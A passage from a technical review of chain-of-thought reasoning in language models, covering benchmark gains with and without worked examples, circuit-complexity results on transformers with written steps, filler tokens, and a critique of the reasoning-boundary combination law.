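| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that need more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries and law school admission questions. The average for mathematics includes GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on it with either prompt, about the same as guessing among four options, so GPQA can't show a gain. Without it, the average gain on mathematics is about 37 points.

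The gain on knowledge questions also comes mostly from mathematics. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects, contains questions that need calculation, including some under headings such as business. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply.

A statistical test gave a similar result. Chain of thought gave a statistically significant improvement in 59 of 182 comparisons, which covered 14 models and 13 datasets in the commonsense, knowledge and soft reasoning groups. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU or its harder version, MMLU Pro.

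The wording of the instruction mattered much less than it had in 2022. Sprague and colleagues tried four common zero-shot instructions with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets and found small differences, with no instruction consistently ahead.

### The gain with and without examples

The most direct evidence comparing the gains is in an appendix to the same paper. Sprague and colleagues ran ten of their 14 models both with and without worked examples, using one to eight examples depending on the dataset. Several datasets, including three of the commonsense sets, had no few-shot version. The four models without few-shot results include the three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

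They concluded that worked examples largely do not change which datasets benefit from chain of thought or by how much, though examples can change the size of the gain on symbolic datasets. This can be checked against their full results. The averages below cover the ten models they ran both with and without examples, or nine for the three MuSR datasets, which are sets of short stories that each end in a question to work out.

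| Dataset | Examples in prompt | Zero-shot CoT gain | Few-shot CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | +55.3 | +54.9 |
| MATH | 4 | +28.1 | +27.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 5 | +9.5 | +8.8 |
| MMLU | 5 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1 | +9.4 | +7.1 |
| MuSR, object placements | 1 | +6.8 | +14.0 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1 | −5.1 | +10.0 |
| ContextHub, deduction (level 1) | 3 | +12.5 | +22.0 |
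| ContextHub, abduction (level 1) | 3 | +13.0 | +4.2 |

On mathematics, the zero-shot and few-shot gains from chain of thought are practically equal. The zero-shot gain is larger by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, too little to conclude that chain of thought helps more without examples. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the gains are small in both settings.

Results on logic puzzles are less consistent. ContextHub tests deduction, which works out what follows from given rules, and abduction, which works backwards from a result to its cause. Examples nearly doubled the gain on deduction but cut it by two thirds on abduction, and the gains changed in the same directions at the harder level of each. Averaging over datasets hides this difference, so "similar in size" describes mathematics better than logic.

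Zero-shot and few-shot CoT scores had also converged. Averaged over the ten models, zero-shot CoT scored 80.7% on GSM8K and few-shot CoT scored 81.3%. Both scored 45.8% on MATH. With text-davinci-002 in 2022, eight examples had raised accuracy on GSM8K by 8 points.

Even the remaining 0.6-point gain from examples on GSM8K comes from a single model, and is probably due to answer extraction. Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.6% without examples and 96.1% with them, but the scoring script could not find an answer in 10.5% of its zero-shot replies, compared with 0.1% of its few-shot replies. If nearly all of those zero-shot replies were correct, the examples only fixed this model's answer format. Across the other nine models, zero-shot CoT scored half a point higher on average.

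### Why the gains concentrate on mathematics and symbols

Sprague and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing a problem into planning and execution. Planning means turning the question into a formal description, such as a short Python program or a set of logical formulas, and execution means working through that description to the answer. They compared few-shot direct answering and few-shot CoT with prompts in which the model first wrote a formal plan, then answered immediately, worked through the plan in steps, or passed it to an external program. That program was a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic.

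On many datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately produced only a small part of the gain. Models needed to write out the execution to do well, especially on mathematics. The external program did better still in most settings, so Sprague and colleagues describe chain of thought as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. Chain of thought helps most on problems that require many exact operations, because the model can write down each intermediate result and reread it for the next operation. Theoretical work on what a transformer can compute with and without written steps supports this explanation.

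GSM8K-Hard, a set of GSM8K problems with larger numbers, provides a simple check on this account because the arithmetic is harder but the plan for each problem is the same. With zero-shot CoT, GPT-4o scored 95.8% on GSM8K and 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85.4% to 34.4%. Most of that loss must come from execution errors, which chain of thought only partly prevents.

The account also predicts that CoT will help little on questions that take several steps but no calculation. This held for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Across the 14 models, average accuracy was 62.4% with zero-shot CoT and 63.5% with direct answering.

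MuSR's team allocation problems ask the solver to assign people to jobs on the basis of a story. They require some calculation, but the instruction to reason lowered accuracy on average. With one worked example, chain of thought helped six of the nine models. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 48.8% to 90.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 65.2% to 89.2%, but the two Qwen models got worse. Sprague and colleagues think the example helps because the last step, from the facts to the answer, is complicated to describe in an instruction and clearer in an example.

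If so, steps help with execution only once a model has a suitable plan, and an example can supply one. Two results are consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on team allocation rose from 63.2% to 80.4% with the instruction alone, presumably because it could work out the method from the description. On Blocksworld, which has exact rules and long sequences of moves, the instruction alone added almost nothing.

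A second exception is harder to explain because it involves no calculation. Wang and colleagues also tested models on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining two facts, such as who a given king's grandchild was. Few-shot CoT raised text-davinci-002's score from 20.6 to 45.2 and text-davinci-003's from 25.1 to 59.5, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the correct answer. These gains are comparable to those on mathematics in 2024.

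A likely reason is that the model has to find the king's child before it can look for that person's child, and writing down the first name makes the second search easier. Here too the model keeps an intermediate result, but in a problem that Sprague and colleagues would not call symbolic. The later models in their study gained nothing on MuSiQue, perhaps because they can combine facts without writing them down, or because the two tests give the model different information. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

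## 2023 to 2024: what written steps let a transformer compute

Sprague and colleagues attributed the gains on mathematics to the model's need to write down intermediate results and reread them. Their experiments do not explain why a model with billions of parameters cannot work through those results internally. Theorists trace the limit to the transformer, the type of neural network that all of these language models use.

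A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and sends it through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the model updates every position using information from earlier positions, but only what the layer below has already computed there. A chain of results that each depend on the previous one therefore needs several layers in a row. A model with 40 layers can do only a fixed number of these dependent operations before it produces its next token, however many independent operations it does in parallel, and a longer problem adds positions without adding layers.

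Writing a token gets round this limit because the token becomes part of the text and enters the bottom layer on the model's next run, called a forward pass. The computation can then continue through the whole stack again. A chain of 200 tokens gives the model 200 further passes, each of which can build on the ones before it, so the number of operations done one after another (serial work) can grow with the length of the chain.

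### Five cups and six swaps

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. The task is to give the final order. A model that writes one line per swap would produce the right-hand column:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1st and 3rd cups | C B A D E |
| 2nd and 5th | C E A D B |
| 3rd and 4th | C E D A B |
| 1st and 2nd | E C D A B |
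| 1st and 5th | B C D A E |
| 2nd and 3rd | B D C A E |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so the work per line stays the same however many swaps there are.

A model that answers directly has to reach B D C A E in one pass. It could apply the six swaps in turn inside its layers, or save time by combining neighbouring swaps. The first round combines swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 into three rearrangements, and two more rounds merge these into one. In general, $n$ swaps take $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up, so 6 swaps take 3 rounds and 1,000 swaps take 10. The model could also memorise the answers. There are ten ways to pick two cups out of five, which gives a million possible sequences of six swaps.

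A model could therefore, in principle, answer this particular problem directly. But it seems impossible for a model with a fixed number of layers to answer directly for any number of swaps, because more swaps need more rounds, and each extra swap makes the memorised table ten times longer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this limit in small transformers they trained on a close relative of the cups problem, with sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. Without written steps, a model with two layers kept track of about the first 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

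Some problems that look serial have a shortcut. In Wei and colleagues' coin puzzle, only the number of flips matters, and a transformer can in principle count them all at once. When cups are swapped, the order matters too. Starting from A B C, swapping the first pair and then the last pair gives B C A, while the opposite order gives C A B. With five cups, knowing whether the number of swaps is even or odd rules out only half of the 120 possible arrangements. He and colleagues show that on long random sequences, a single pass can do no better than guess among the other 60, provided that a standard conjecture holds. This limit does not apply to four cups or fewer, because a fixed number of rounds is then enough for any number of swaps.

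### Four classes of problem

The conjecture concerns circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine the outputs of earlier gates. A circuit's depth, the length of the longest path from its input to its output, measures serial work. Complexity theorists group problems into classes by the kind of circuit or program that can solve them as the input length $n$ grows. In the three circuit classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

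| Class | What it allows | Problems it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two $n$-digit numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible | Parity (is the number of ones odd or even?), multiplication, sorting |
| NC¹ | Depth in proportion to $\log n$; gates with at most two inputs | The cups problem, evaluating logical formulas |
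| P | Any program whose running time grows no faster than a power of $n$ | Linear equations, finding a path through a network |

Each class contains the one above it. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit can compute parity. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though most complexity theorists believe it. The cups problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, in the sense that a TC⁰ circuit for it would yield TC⁰ circuits for every other problem in the class. The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can follow the cups directly therefore depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

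The assumption matters because a transformer that answers without written steps belongs to TC⁰ or below. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results point this way. Most of them assume log precision, meaning that the model stores its numbers with just enough digits to count positions in the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that use a fixed number of digits and round after every operation, as real ones do. These stay within AC⁰, which provably does not contain the cups problem, so showing that they cannot solve it requires no conjecture. But this result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and real models have a maximum text length.

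### Three results on written steps

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They did the arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number was a single token. If precision is logarithmic and TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any width polynomial in the problem's length, there is a length at which no such transformer can answer every problem directly.

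With written steps, a small transformer of constant width can solve problems of any length, using five layers for expressions and four for equations. For expressions, the chain carries out one operation per line and copies down the rest. Modulo 7, for example, $(2+3)\times(4-1)$ becomes $5\times(4-1)$, then $5\times3$, then 1, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. For equations, the chain follows the textbook method of eliminating one variable at a time.

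These proofs show that suitable weights exist, and Feng and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They trained small transformers on a million examples per task. Three-layer models trained on worked-out solutions were almost always right, while most models trained to give only the answer stayed below 60% accuracy. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

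How much power a transformer gains depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$ with a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

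Any problem that the machine solves in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer solves with about $t(n)$ written tokens. In the other direction, the machine can imitate the transformer in roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This gives a scale:

| Tokens written on an input of length $n$ | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where so few steps help |
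| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a path connects two points in a directed network |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The left half of the formula relies on an idealised transformer. Its attention heads, the parts of a layer that read earlier positions, average evenly over only the positions they select, and they cannot select the current position. The model also uses a slightly generalised version of a standard rescaling operation. The limits on the right hold with or without these idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

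Li and colleagues reached a similar result for fixed precision by having each written token compute the value of one gate in a circuit. A transformer that writes $T$ tokens can then solve anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can, because each new token depends on at most two earlier values. The construction allows different weights for each input length, so it doesn't provide one model that works for all lengths. They also explain that a chain of about $\log n$ tokens adds nothing beyond AC⁰ because there are few enough possible chains of that length for a circuit to check them all in parallel.

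Written steps could help a model in training simply because they contain more information than the answer alone. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained some small transformers with the intermediate results as extra targets, but never fed those results back in as text. On rearrangements of five objects, transformers without a written chain mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only those that wrote the chain and read it back did well.

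### How many steps a problem needs

These constructions show how many steps are enough, but a shorter chain might also work. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum chain lengths for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position. For parity, the length of the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

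The proof fixes some of the input bits so that every attention head attends to them. Each written token then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, also fixing the bits its tokens depend on determines the whole chain and the answer, but leaves many bits free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong for one of the two inputs.

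Amiri and colleagues found similar minimum numbers of steps for the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and paths in networks. The proofs don't rely on unproved conjectures, but they cover only the hardest inputs and only this type of transformer. Parity, multiplication and the median all lie in TC⁰, so some log-precision transformers might not need written steps for them. Still, transformers have trouble learning parity on long inputs without written steps. Hahn and Rofin, whose earlier work Amiri and colleagues build on, attribute this to training, which rarely finds the very finely balanced weights needed when every input bit can change the answer.

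*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) used a different simplification, which limits how much information can flow through the text. Wherever the text is cut in two, only a short summary and a few individual tokens from the first part can reach the second part in a single step. Under this limit, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input length for three problems: deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, deciding whether a list contains two numbers whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number, and the path problem. Parity needs no chain in this model, because a single bit is enough to summarise the first part.

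Both simplified models imply that the path problem needs long chains, but they give completely different results for parity. A minimum chain length from either model applies to real systems only as far as the simplification holds. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grew about linearly with problem size on all three of their problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and accuracy fell substantially when they capped the budget too low. Both models wrote far more tokens than the minimum, so shorter chains may be possible, but chain length would still have to grow with the problem.

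To test shorter chains, He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply a sequence of permutations and write only every second running result, or every third, and so on. Models that skipped any results stayed at chance, while those that wrote every result scored 100%. In a similar test on parity, Amiri and colleagues' transformers still succeeded when they wrote only about every third step.

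### Filler tokens

The benefit of written steps depends on their content as well as on the extra passes they add. Wei and colleagues had already found that writing a row of dots before the answer did not help LaMDA. According to the theory, this is because a dot has the same content whatever the model has computed, so it takes no result from the top layer back to the bottom. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but they all work in parallel within the same number of layers.

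This extra width may still be useful. He and colleagues cite *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) as evidence that filler can reproduce some of the gains from a chain of thought. By their own analysis, this works only on problems that split into parallel parts. For parity, Amiri and colleagues prove that a chain of dots in their simplified transformer would have to grow faster than any power of the input length, whereas a chain of ordinary steps need only grow in proportion to it. When they trained real transformers on parity, dots helped much less than steps did.

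He and colleagues also tested filler on models that had already learned to reason in writing. Their small transformers multiplied sequences of permutations perfectly with a chain of thought. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among the 60 possible answers.

They then tested four open reasoning models, which had been trained to write long reasoning unprompted. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by 52 to 60 points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. He and colleagues take these to be the problems that the models can solve without serial work. That interpretation is less certain than the result for rearrangements, because nobody knows how much of MATH a single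 pass could solve in principle. Answering straight after a block of meaningless text is also unlike the models' training, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with serial work.

### Worked examples and the theorems

Feng and colleagues expressly did not address which prompt makes a model write out steps. The theorems compare writing steps with not writing them and have no bearing on whether the instruction or the examples should work better.

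Worked examples do not change a problem's complexity class. A fixed set of examples makes every input longer by the same amount and adds no layers. A model that reads eight examples and then answers directly still makes a single pass, and a circuit with those examples built in would still have fixed depth. With or without examples, a transformer needs written steps to get beyond TC⁰. The theorems help explain why $G_0$ and $G_k$ can both be large, but they do not determine the sign of $G_0 - G_k$ or of $L$.

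A prompt can still matter indirectly. Examples with very short solutions might lead a model to write fewer steps than a problem needs, and examples can also supply a method, as they did in Blocksworld. The theorems do not cover how a trained model uses its prompt.

The theorems also can't explain how much chain-of-thought helps on a particular benchmark. A GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps, so the theory allows a large enough model to answer it directly. The large gain that Sprague and colleagues measured on GSM8K therefore depends on what their models had learned to do in a single pass.

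Models can also fail at problems that the theory allows them to solve. He and colleagues put their rearrangement problem into words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's reasoning models. With reasoning, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without reasoning, it never scored above 3%, but it did equally badly on two similar problems that a single pass can solve in principle. Its failure without reasoning is therefore weak evidence for the theorems. The theorems also don't establish the difficulty at which a given model begins to fail even with written steps, which Chen and colleagues tried to measure with the reasoning boundary.

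## 2024: the reasoning boundary and its combination law

Chen and colleagues look for that point by experiment. They give a model problems of increasing difficulty, record how often it succeeds at each level, and call the hardest level at which it still reaches a chosen accuracy its reasoning boundary. Difficulty can be the number of steps a problem takes or the size of the numbers in it. They described the framework in an October 2024 preprint and published a revised version at NeurIPS 2024. *RBF++* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) extended it to newer reasoning models and to problems with images. The formulas differ across the three texts, and some of the differences affect what the framework claims.

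### The boundary and the three regions

Suppose that a model scores as follows on problems of one to six steps. The numbers are invented.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 99 | 96 | 93 | 74 | 30 | 5 |

The boundary depends on the accuracy required. At 90% it is three steps, and at 10% it is five. For a model $m$, a task $t$ and a required accuracy $K$, the definition is

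$$\mathcal{B}_{K}(t\mid m)=\sup\{\,d : \mathrm{Acc}(t\mid d,m)\ge K\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(t\mid d,m)$ is the model's accuracy on problems of difficulty $d$. The supremum, sup, is here just the greatest value in the set.

None of the three texts gives the formula this way. The preprint has $= K$ instead of $\ge K$. That works for a smooth curve, but no level in the example scores exactly 90%, so the model would have no boundary. The conference version and the 2025 extension both have $\le K$, which is the wrong way round. The example model scores 90% or less at four, five and six steps, so its boundary would be six, only because the test stopped there. Adding harder problems to the test would raise this "boundary" without limit. Both texts define the boundary correctly in words (the extension describes the greatest difficulty at which accuracy exceeds the threshold), so the inequality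 is probably a slip in the formula and not a change of method.

The thresholds of 90% and 10% divide problems into three regions. The model solves feasible problems more than 90% of the time, infeasible ones less than 10% of the time, and partly feasible ones at some rate in between. In the example, problems of one to three steps are feasible, those of six steps are infeasible, and those of four or five steps are partly feasible. The papers abbreviate the regions as CFRB, CIRB and PFRB, where RB stands for "reasoning boundary", although each region is a range of problems and not a point. As a real example, GPT-3.5-Turbo multiplied correctly more than 90% of the time when the product was at most about 220,000, and less than 10% of the time when it was above 2 million.

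### Combining skills

Chen and colleagues divide the work in a word problem much as Sprague and colleagues do, into planning and calculation. They measure a boundary for each skill and combine the two with a formula they call the combination law:

$$\mathcal{B}(c,p)=\frac{1}{\dfrac{N_1}{\mathcal{B}(c)-b_1}+\dfrac{N_2}{\mathcal{B}(p)-b_2}}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(c)$ is the calculation boundary and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ the planning boundary, both at the same required accuracy. The weights $N_1$ and $N_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that depend on the task. For $n$ skills, the conference version gives

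$$\mathcal{B}(t_1,\dots,t_n)\approx\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\dfrac{N_i}{\mathcal{B}(t_i)-b_i}}$$

With weights of 1 and offsets of 0, a calculation boundary of 6 and a planning boundary of 3 combine to 2, because $1/6+1/3=1/2$. Changing one skill at a time gives:

| Calculation boundary | Planning boundary | Combined boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| unlimited | 3 | 3 |

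Doubling the stronger skill adds 0.4 to the combined boundary, and doubling the weaker one adds 1. Even with a perfect calculator, the combined boundary is only 3, because planning still limits the model. Chen and colleagues use this limiting case to explain why giving a model tools helps. With general constants, the limit is $(\mathcal{B}(p)-b_2)/N_2$.

The 2024 paper describes the law as a weighted harmonic mean, which is true only if the weights add up to 1. For example, the ordinary harmonic mean of 6 and 3, which uses weights of one half, is 4. With weights of 1, the combined boundary is always below that of the weaker skill, but with weights that add up to 1 and no offsets, it lies between the boundaries of the two skills.

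The weights also have to convert units, because the calculation boundary is the size of a product and the planning boundary is a number of steps. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 90% boundaries were about 220,000 for calculation and 2 for planning. With weights of 1, these combine to 1.99998, so calculation has practically no effect. For calculation to count as much as planning, its weight would have to be about 110,000. The formula therefore gives little information about a real task until somebody has fitted the constants.

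### The proof in the preprint

Chen and colleagues call the law "more of an empirical formula" in the preprint's checklist. Qin, Chen and colleagues call both the boundary and its combined form hypotheses in slides about the work. However, the preprint's appendix offers a proof, which begins with two definitions and two assumptions.

Definition 1 says that if one skill is unlimited, the combined boundary depends only on the others. This is reasonable, and the perfect calculator in the table is an instance of it. But the formula that is supposed to express it is a sum:

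$$\mathcal{B}(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\mathcal{B}(\infty,t_2,\dots,t_n)+\mathcal{B}(t_1,\infty,\dots,t_n)+\dots+\mathcal{B}(t_1,t_2,\dots,\infty)$$

In the main text, $t_i$ names a task, but here it stands for the boundary of skill $i$. For two skills, the rule makes the combined boundary the sum of the separate ones. Boundaries of 6 and 3 would give 9, so the model could handle harder problems when it needs both skills than when it needs only one.

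Definition 2 says that if every skill is unlimited, so is the combined boundary. This contradicts the sum rule. Setting $t_1=\infty$ in the two-skill case gives

$$\mathcal{B}(\infty,t_2)=\mathcal{B}(\infty,t_2)+\mathcal{B}(\infty,\infty)$$

If $\mathcal{B}(\infty,t_2)$ is finite, $\mathcal{B}(\infty,\infty)$ must be zero, but Definition 2 makes it infinite.

The assumptions are that the combination function is continuously differentiable, meaning smooth with no corners, and that the skills are mutually independent.

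The proof then changes variables. It sets $t_i=1/x_i+b_i$, so that $x_i=1/(t_i-b_i)$, and writes $\mathcal{B}^*$ for the reciprocal $1/\mathcal{B}$. An unlimited skill now has $x_i=0$, which is useful because a function can be approximated near zero but not near infinity. The next line, which Chen and colleagues say follows from the sum rule, is

$$\mathcal{B}^*(x_1,\dots,x_n)=(n-1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{B}^*(0,\dots,x_i,\dots,0)$$

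This line does not follow from the sum rule, because it applies the rule to $1/\mathcal{B}$ instead of $\mathcal{B}$, and the reciprocal of a sum is not the sum of the reciprocals. For boundaries of 6 and 3, the original rule gives 9, but this line gives $1/6+1/3=1/2$, a boundary of 2. The line does agree with Definition 2, since $\mathcal{B}^*(0,\dots,0)=0$ means that a model with unlimited skills has an unlimited boundary. Chen and colleagues probably meant the rule for the reciprocal, but that would be a new assumption that already contains most of the law.

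The last step is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a smooth function near a point with a straight line of the same slope. Each term becomes $N_i(x_i-k_i)$, where $k_i$ is the point of expansion and $N_i$ is the slope there. Chen and colleagues drop all higher terms and treat the slope as constant because it changed little in the range they observed. They report that $k_i$ is typically 0 in experiments. The expansion omits the function's value at $k_i$, which is correct if $k_i=0$ and generally wrong otherwise. They also replace $t_i$, which they cannot measure, with the boundary of the skill tested on its own, and concede in a footnote that the two "are not completely equivalent".

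This gives the preprint's version of the law, which has an extra factor of $n-1$ in front of the sum:

$$\mathcal{B}(t_1,\dots,t_n)\approx\frac{1}{(n-1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\dfrac{N_i}{\mathcal{B}(t_i)-b_i}}$$

### The factor in front of the sum

The factor comes from applying the sum rule repeatedly until only single skills remain. With two skills, each appears once. With three, the rule gives three pairs, and each skill belongs to two of them, so it appears twice. With four, the rule gives four groups of three. Each skill belongs to three groups and is counted twice in each, so it appears six times. In general, the factor for $n$ skills is $n-1$ times the factor for $n-1$ skills, so it equals $(n-1)!$.

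| Number of skills | Factor from the sum rule | Factor in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 24 | 4 |

The preprint applies the law to at most three skills, where the two factors are equal, so the error did not affect any of its formulas for particular tasks.

More seriously, neither factor is compatible with Definition 1. In the earlier example, boundaries of 6 and 3 combine to 2, and adding a third, unlimited skill should leave the combined boundary at 2. The factor for three skills instead lowers it to $1/(2\times 1/2)=1$, while the formula without a factor keeps it at 2.

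The preprint is also inconsistent about this. Its three-skill laws, for a prompting method and for mathematics in several languages, include the factor of 2. But the formula in its tutorial on using the framework, which reaches three skills by splitting one in two, omits it. Fitting the weights can hide the discrepancy, because doubling every weight has the same effect as a factor of 2. However, weights fitted for two skills would then no longer be valid once a third is added.

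### The rewritten proof

The conference version replaces the sum rule, and the 2025 extension repeats the new proof almost unchanged. It starts from the difficulty $\mathcal{D}$ that a model has with each skill and assumes that difficulties add:

$$\mathcal{D}(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\mathcal{D}(t_1)+\dots+\mathcal{D}(t_n)$$

It then defines the boundary as the reciprocal of difficulty. Each skill occurs once in this sum, so the later texts have no factor of $n-1$ or $(n-1)!$. Chen and colleagues now apply the same Taylor expansion to $\mathcal{D}$ and again get the weights and offsets from it.

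This removes the contradictions, but only by assuming nearly all of the law. If difficulties add and a boundary is one divided by a difficulty, then $1/\mathcal{B}=1/\mathcal{B}(c)+1/\mathcal{B}(p)$ follows immediately, which is the law with weights of 1. Neither text derives the assumption that difficulties add from how models work.

The word "difficulty" also changes meaning between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, it is a property of a problem, such as its number of steps, and the boundary is the greatest difficulty the model can manage. In the appendix, it measures how hard a skill is for the model, and a greater difficulty means a lower boundary. Each use makes sense on its own, but the proof doesn't connect them.

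Most of the proof's assumptions are unnecessary for a weaker result, the law without the factor. A first-order expansion of $\mathcal{B}^*$ around zero in all its variables gives $\mathcal{B}^*\approx N_1x_1+\dots+N_nx_n$. The constant term is 0 because a model with unlimited skills is defined to have an unlimited boundary. This derivation needs neither a sum rule nor independent skills, but it does need every $x_i$ to be small, meaning that the model is already very good at every skill. A planning boundary of two steps gives $x=1/2$ when the offset is 0, which is not small. The approximation is therefore least reliable for a model's weak skills, which affect the combined boundary most.

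The smoothness assumption also needs justification, because it rules out an obvious rival to the law without any evidence against it. Under this rival, the weakest skill alone sets the limit, so boundaries of 6 and 3 combine to 3 and a better calculator would not raise it. In the proof's variables, the rival is $\mathcal{B}^*=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which is not smooth because it has a corner wherever the two skills are equal.

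### Where accuracy comes in

A reasoning boundary is defined only relative to a required accuracy, but accuracy does not appear in either proof of the combination law. Chen and colleagues apply the same law at 90% and at 10% accuracy. Whether it should hold at either level depends on how quickly accuracy falls as problems get harder, as a simple model shows.

Suppose that the model solves a problem only if it plans and calculates correctly, and that errors in the two are statistically independent, so that the accuracies multiply. A problem at both 90% boundaries at once would then have a success rate of 81%. Suppose also that one scale of difficulty $d$ applies to both skills, and that the accuracy of each skill with boundary $B$ is $0.9^{d/B}$. For boundaries of 6 and 3, the combined accuracy is

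$$0.9^{d/6}\times 0.9^{d/3}=0.9^{d/2}$$

which equals 90% at $d=2$. This is exactly the combination law with weights of 1 and offsets of 0. So there is a set of conditions under which the law is correct, and these conditions have a clear meaning, unlike the sum rule.

But accuracy would then fall slowly, and a skill with 90% accuracy at a given difficulty would still have 10% at about 22 times that difficulty. GPT-3.5-Turbo's planning accuracy fell much faster, from above 90% on problems with fewer than two steps to below 10% on problems with more than four. If each skill's accuracy followed $0.9^{(d/B)^{4.45}}$, falling from 90% to 10% when the difficulty doubled, boundaries of 6 and 3 would combine to 2.97. That is almost the same as the rival rule's 3, and well above the 2 that the law gives with weights of 1. When accuracy falls this sharply, the weakest skill almost entirely determines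 the combined boundary, and the law could match that only with fitted weights.

### Skills without a measurement

The 2025 extension adds two ways to handle skills that are hard to measure, such as knowledge of a subject or the ability to read an image. One is to replace the missing term $N_i/(\mathcal{B}(t_i)-b_i)$ with a constant $z$. This assumes that the skill matters about equally across the dataset. If planning and calculation have boundaries of 3 and 6 and the unmeasured skill contributes $z=1/2$, the combined boundary is $1/(1/3+1/6+1/2)=1$.

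The other device is to split a skill in two. Chen and colleagues give knowledge of the subject and perception of the image separate boundaries, which combine by the same law. The algebra is consistent, but it doesn't determine the two parts. A boundary of 3 splits equally well into 6 and 6 or into 4 and 12, so a split explains something only if somebody measures both parts independently. Chen and colleagues also note that leaving out a skill changes only the constant, which makes the framework easy to apply to new tasks and, for the same reason, hard to prove wrong.

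They estimate the constant $z$ by direct answering, reasoning that a model that writes no steps uses neither its planning nor its calculation boundary, so only the unmeasured skill limits it. This is doubtful, since a model answering a mathematics problem directly still has to plan and calculate within a single pass. Taken literally, the law would also always put chain of thought behind direct answering, because every extra term in the denominator lowers the result. In the example above, direct answering would have a boundary of $1/z=2$, while chain of thought would have a boundary of 1. The large gains from chain of thought on mathematics contradict this. Treating $z$ as a number that a direct-answering test helps to fit, and not as the reciprocal of a real boundary on the same scale, avoids the contradiction.

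### Fitting the constants and finding the boundary

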